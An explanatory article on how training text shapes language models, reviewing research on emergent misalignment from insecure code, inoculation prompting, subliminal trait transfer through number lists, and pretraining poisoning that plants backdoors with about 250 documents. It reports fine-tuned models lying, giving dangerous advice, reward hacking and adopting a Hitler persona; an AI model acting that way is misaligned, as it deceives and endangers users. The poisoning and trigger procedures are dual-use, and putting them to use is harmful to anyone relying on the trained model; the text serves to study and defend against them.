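Whoever writes a language model's training text influences it more directly than the raters who judge its outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on pairs of prompts and responses. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, and the writer of the responses as the demonstrator.

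The training loss measures only how well a model predicts the source's responses, but the model can still acquire other characteristics of the source. This can happen whether the source intends harm or merely has a trait that affects its outputs.

### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not disclose them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to many others.

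The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The original study had two controls. One used secure code, and the other kept the insecure responses but changed the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

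The teaching control is the more revealing because its responses were identical to the harmful ones. The difference therefore cannot come from the real intentions of whoever wrote the code, but it might come from the intentions a reader would infer. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for flawed code explains the assistant's behaviour, so a reader need not assume malice.

Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful assistant adds an unrequested flaw to 5% of its answers and a malicious one to 80%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 16. If the odds start at a million to one against, five flawed answers make them about even. If the user asks for the flaw, both assistants supply it, so even 6,000 flawed answers leave the odds unchanged. A model that learned to imitate the more probable assistant would therefore behave badly on other subjects only if the flaws were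 unrequested.

### Does the model infer intent?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts this explanation with one in which training changes the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. This second explanation involves no inference about the author.

Nadaf compared the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter model on the unrequested and teaching versions of the insecure code. The step on unrequested code pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The average difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than either. After training, models given the unrequested code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time,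 compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models given the teaching version. The stated purpose affected the first step as the intent explanation predicts, but this model's behaviour after training did not reproduce the original control result.

The control also turned out to produce some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a classroom framing like the one in the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either kind of prompt, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the innocent reason confined the misalignment to contexts like the training data but did not remove it.

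Similarity to the training data may explain that pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each test prompt and the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such link between distance and harm, so the researchers doubt that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona.

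Another possible explanation, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that general misalignment is a more stable and lower-loss solution than misbehaviour limited to one task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. But erosion alone does not explain why training on the same code caused much less misalignment when the user asked for it.

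Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each. The misalignment appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Training on a source's outputs can cause emergent misalignment even if the source neither intends nor does harm. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused it by training GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model associated these harmless answers with malign intent. If so, a model trained by imitation can infer the wrong intent from an eccentric demonstrator, as an IRL method can.

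### Supplying a reason during training

In inoculation prompting, developers change the apparent reason for an unwanted behaviour by adding an instruction during training that asks for it. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

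To reduce emergent misalignment, they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, the unusual tastes and examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the criterion for success. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each data set. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention flaws in the code did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

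Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, and the instruction raises this to 0.9. If we treat the answer as a single choice, its logarithmic loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Training raises the answer's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model then has less to learn, so it changes less in general.

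In a further test, they first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation, which it had not before. Teaching the model a similar link between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

Tan and colleagues regard the teaching control as another case of inoculation. Their interpretation weakens the control as evidence that models infer intent, because a request for insecure code makes the code less surprising as well as less suspicious, and either effect could explain the result.

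Inoculation also leaves some of the behaviour in place. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues told them "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that caused no such answers in the original model. In another experiment, they trained models on personal answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when given the answer format used in training. Inoculated models almost never did so without the added instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

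Training a model on its own responses was a partial solution. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, it reduced misalignment under the inoculation instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

To inoculate a model against a deliberate attacker, developers also have to guess the kind of attack, though not its details. Tan and colleagues built a data set in which insecure code appeared only after a secret trigger. An instruction describing an assistant that turned evil whenever it saw "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor, even without naming the trigger. Instructions that described an evil or unusual assistant without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

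### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A reviewer who knows about security can see what is wrong with insecure code. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a particular animal.
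2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In their own version of the experiment, with 10,000 lists, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate rose to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%. The teacher only continued lists of numbers, with no plan to influence anyone, but its preference slightly changed which numbers it chose.

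Cloud and colleagues proved why this can happen in an idealised case where teacher and student start with the same parameters and each takes one small training step. The following version assumes that the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let L be the loss that the teacher reduced in order to acquire its trait. It moved in the direction d = −∇L, by a small amount ε. On any input, its outputs therefore changed by about εJd, where the matrix J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. To match those outputs, the student takes the step ηεJᵀJd, where η is its step size. Its own trait loss changes by

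∇L · (ηεJᵀJd) = −ηε‖Jd‖².

To a first approximation, copying the teacher on any input either moves the student towards the trait or leaves the trait unchanged.

For example, a parameter might raise both a model's preference for owls and its tendency to write the number 7. Training the teacher to prefer owls increases this parameter, so its lists contain more sevens. Training a student on these lists increases the same parameter, and with it the student's preference for owls. In a student with different starting values, the parameters that affect how often it writes 7 might not affect its preference for owls. The student's J then differs from the teacher's, the result is no longer a square, and the change in the trait loss can have either sign.

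*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the argument still held over many training steps, as in real training. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognised 55.3% of real digits, compared with about 10% by chance. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

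Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to several steps in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They found that random noise transfers the skill better than structured images because it activates more of the network, and that too few extra outputs limit the transfer.

### Do teacher and student have to match?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different initial parameter values, which suggested that teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They trained students on number lists from teachers with animal preferences, and compared each with control students whose lists came from an unbiased model. Most of the models belonged to Pythia, a family of small open models.

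| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial values, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial values | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increases are in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. Transfer between different models occurred but was usually tiny, so choosing a different base model for the student reduces the risk without removing it.

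This protection may disappear if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as in many methods for training small models from large ones. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in their tests on small models.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, called LoRA, but not when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also nearly vanished when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect after training all the parameters, though in a much smaller model.

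Scrambling the data is also an unreliable defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for earlier findings that shuffling or paraphrasing destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in another model family.

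It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student of an owl-loving teacher may learn to like owls or just to mention them more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A change in the student's answers is therefore weak evidence of exactly what the teacher wanted.

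### A few hundred poisoned documents

Some people who write training text intend harm. Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this text an attacker would need to control to plant a backdoor.

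The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data when the researchers varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

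This is a problem for any defence that tolerates a fixed fraction of bad data. A tolerance of 0.1% would allow 260 million of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens to be poisoned. At the average length of the poisoned documents, that is about 155,000 documents, roughly 620 times the 250 that the attack needed. To keep the number of poisoned documents allowed below 250, the permitted fraction would have to halve each time the data set doubled.

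Bounds on average error, like the one for median-of-means training, don't rule out backdoors in language models either. The poisoned fraction is still a reasonable measure of general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in that fraction.

A defence against backdoors has to limit the number of poisoned documents that get through. If a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about 25,000, whatever the size of the data set. The number needed varies with the behaviour the attacker wants to implant. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden misuse of software tools in a fine-tuned model, found no successful backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Backdoors commonly succeeded at about 1,000, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered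 more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Newer results on this question are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the data survived this training, and more strongly in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference for one name over another that needed no trigger. Instruction training removed more of that effect in larger models, which kept less than 15% of it. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger may be harder to train away, since ordinary training examples never bring it out.

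### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding good examples can hide bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with four times as many examples of a helpful assistant. The model then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when it had to format its answers as Python code. It had linked the bad behaviour to the format in which it appeared, creating a trigger that nobody had planted. Testers can look for such accidental triggers by using prompts that resemble the training data, but an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

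Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data could not create alone. They told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. A new student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

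They explain this with a regression model. To illustrate, suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of a weight t for the number task and a weight g for the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so fitting these examples requires only that t + g = 1. If training keeps t² + 9g² as small as possible, because the name is a weaker cue than the task, the result is t = 0.9 and g = 0.1. A question from Michael about something else then scores only 0.1. The clean examples contain the task without the name and should produce no German, so they force t to 0. Then g must be 1, so Michael's name alone is enough to produce an answer in German.

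The same thing can happen with inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that all showed reward hacking under an inoculation instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%, even though less of the data showed reward hacking.

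Influence-based selection has a related weakness, because an example that scores as harmless in one data set may be harmful in another. A developer who tested the German teacher's lists by training a model only on them would have found nothing wrong.
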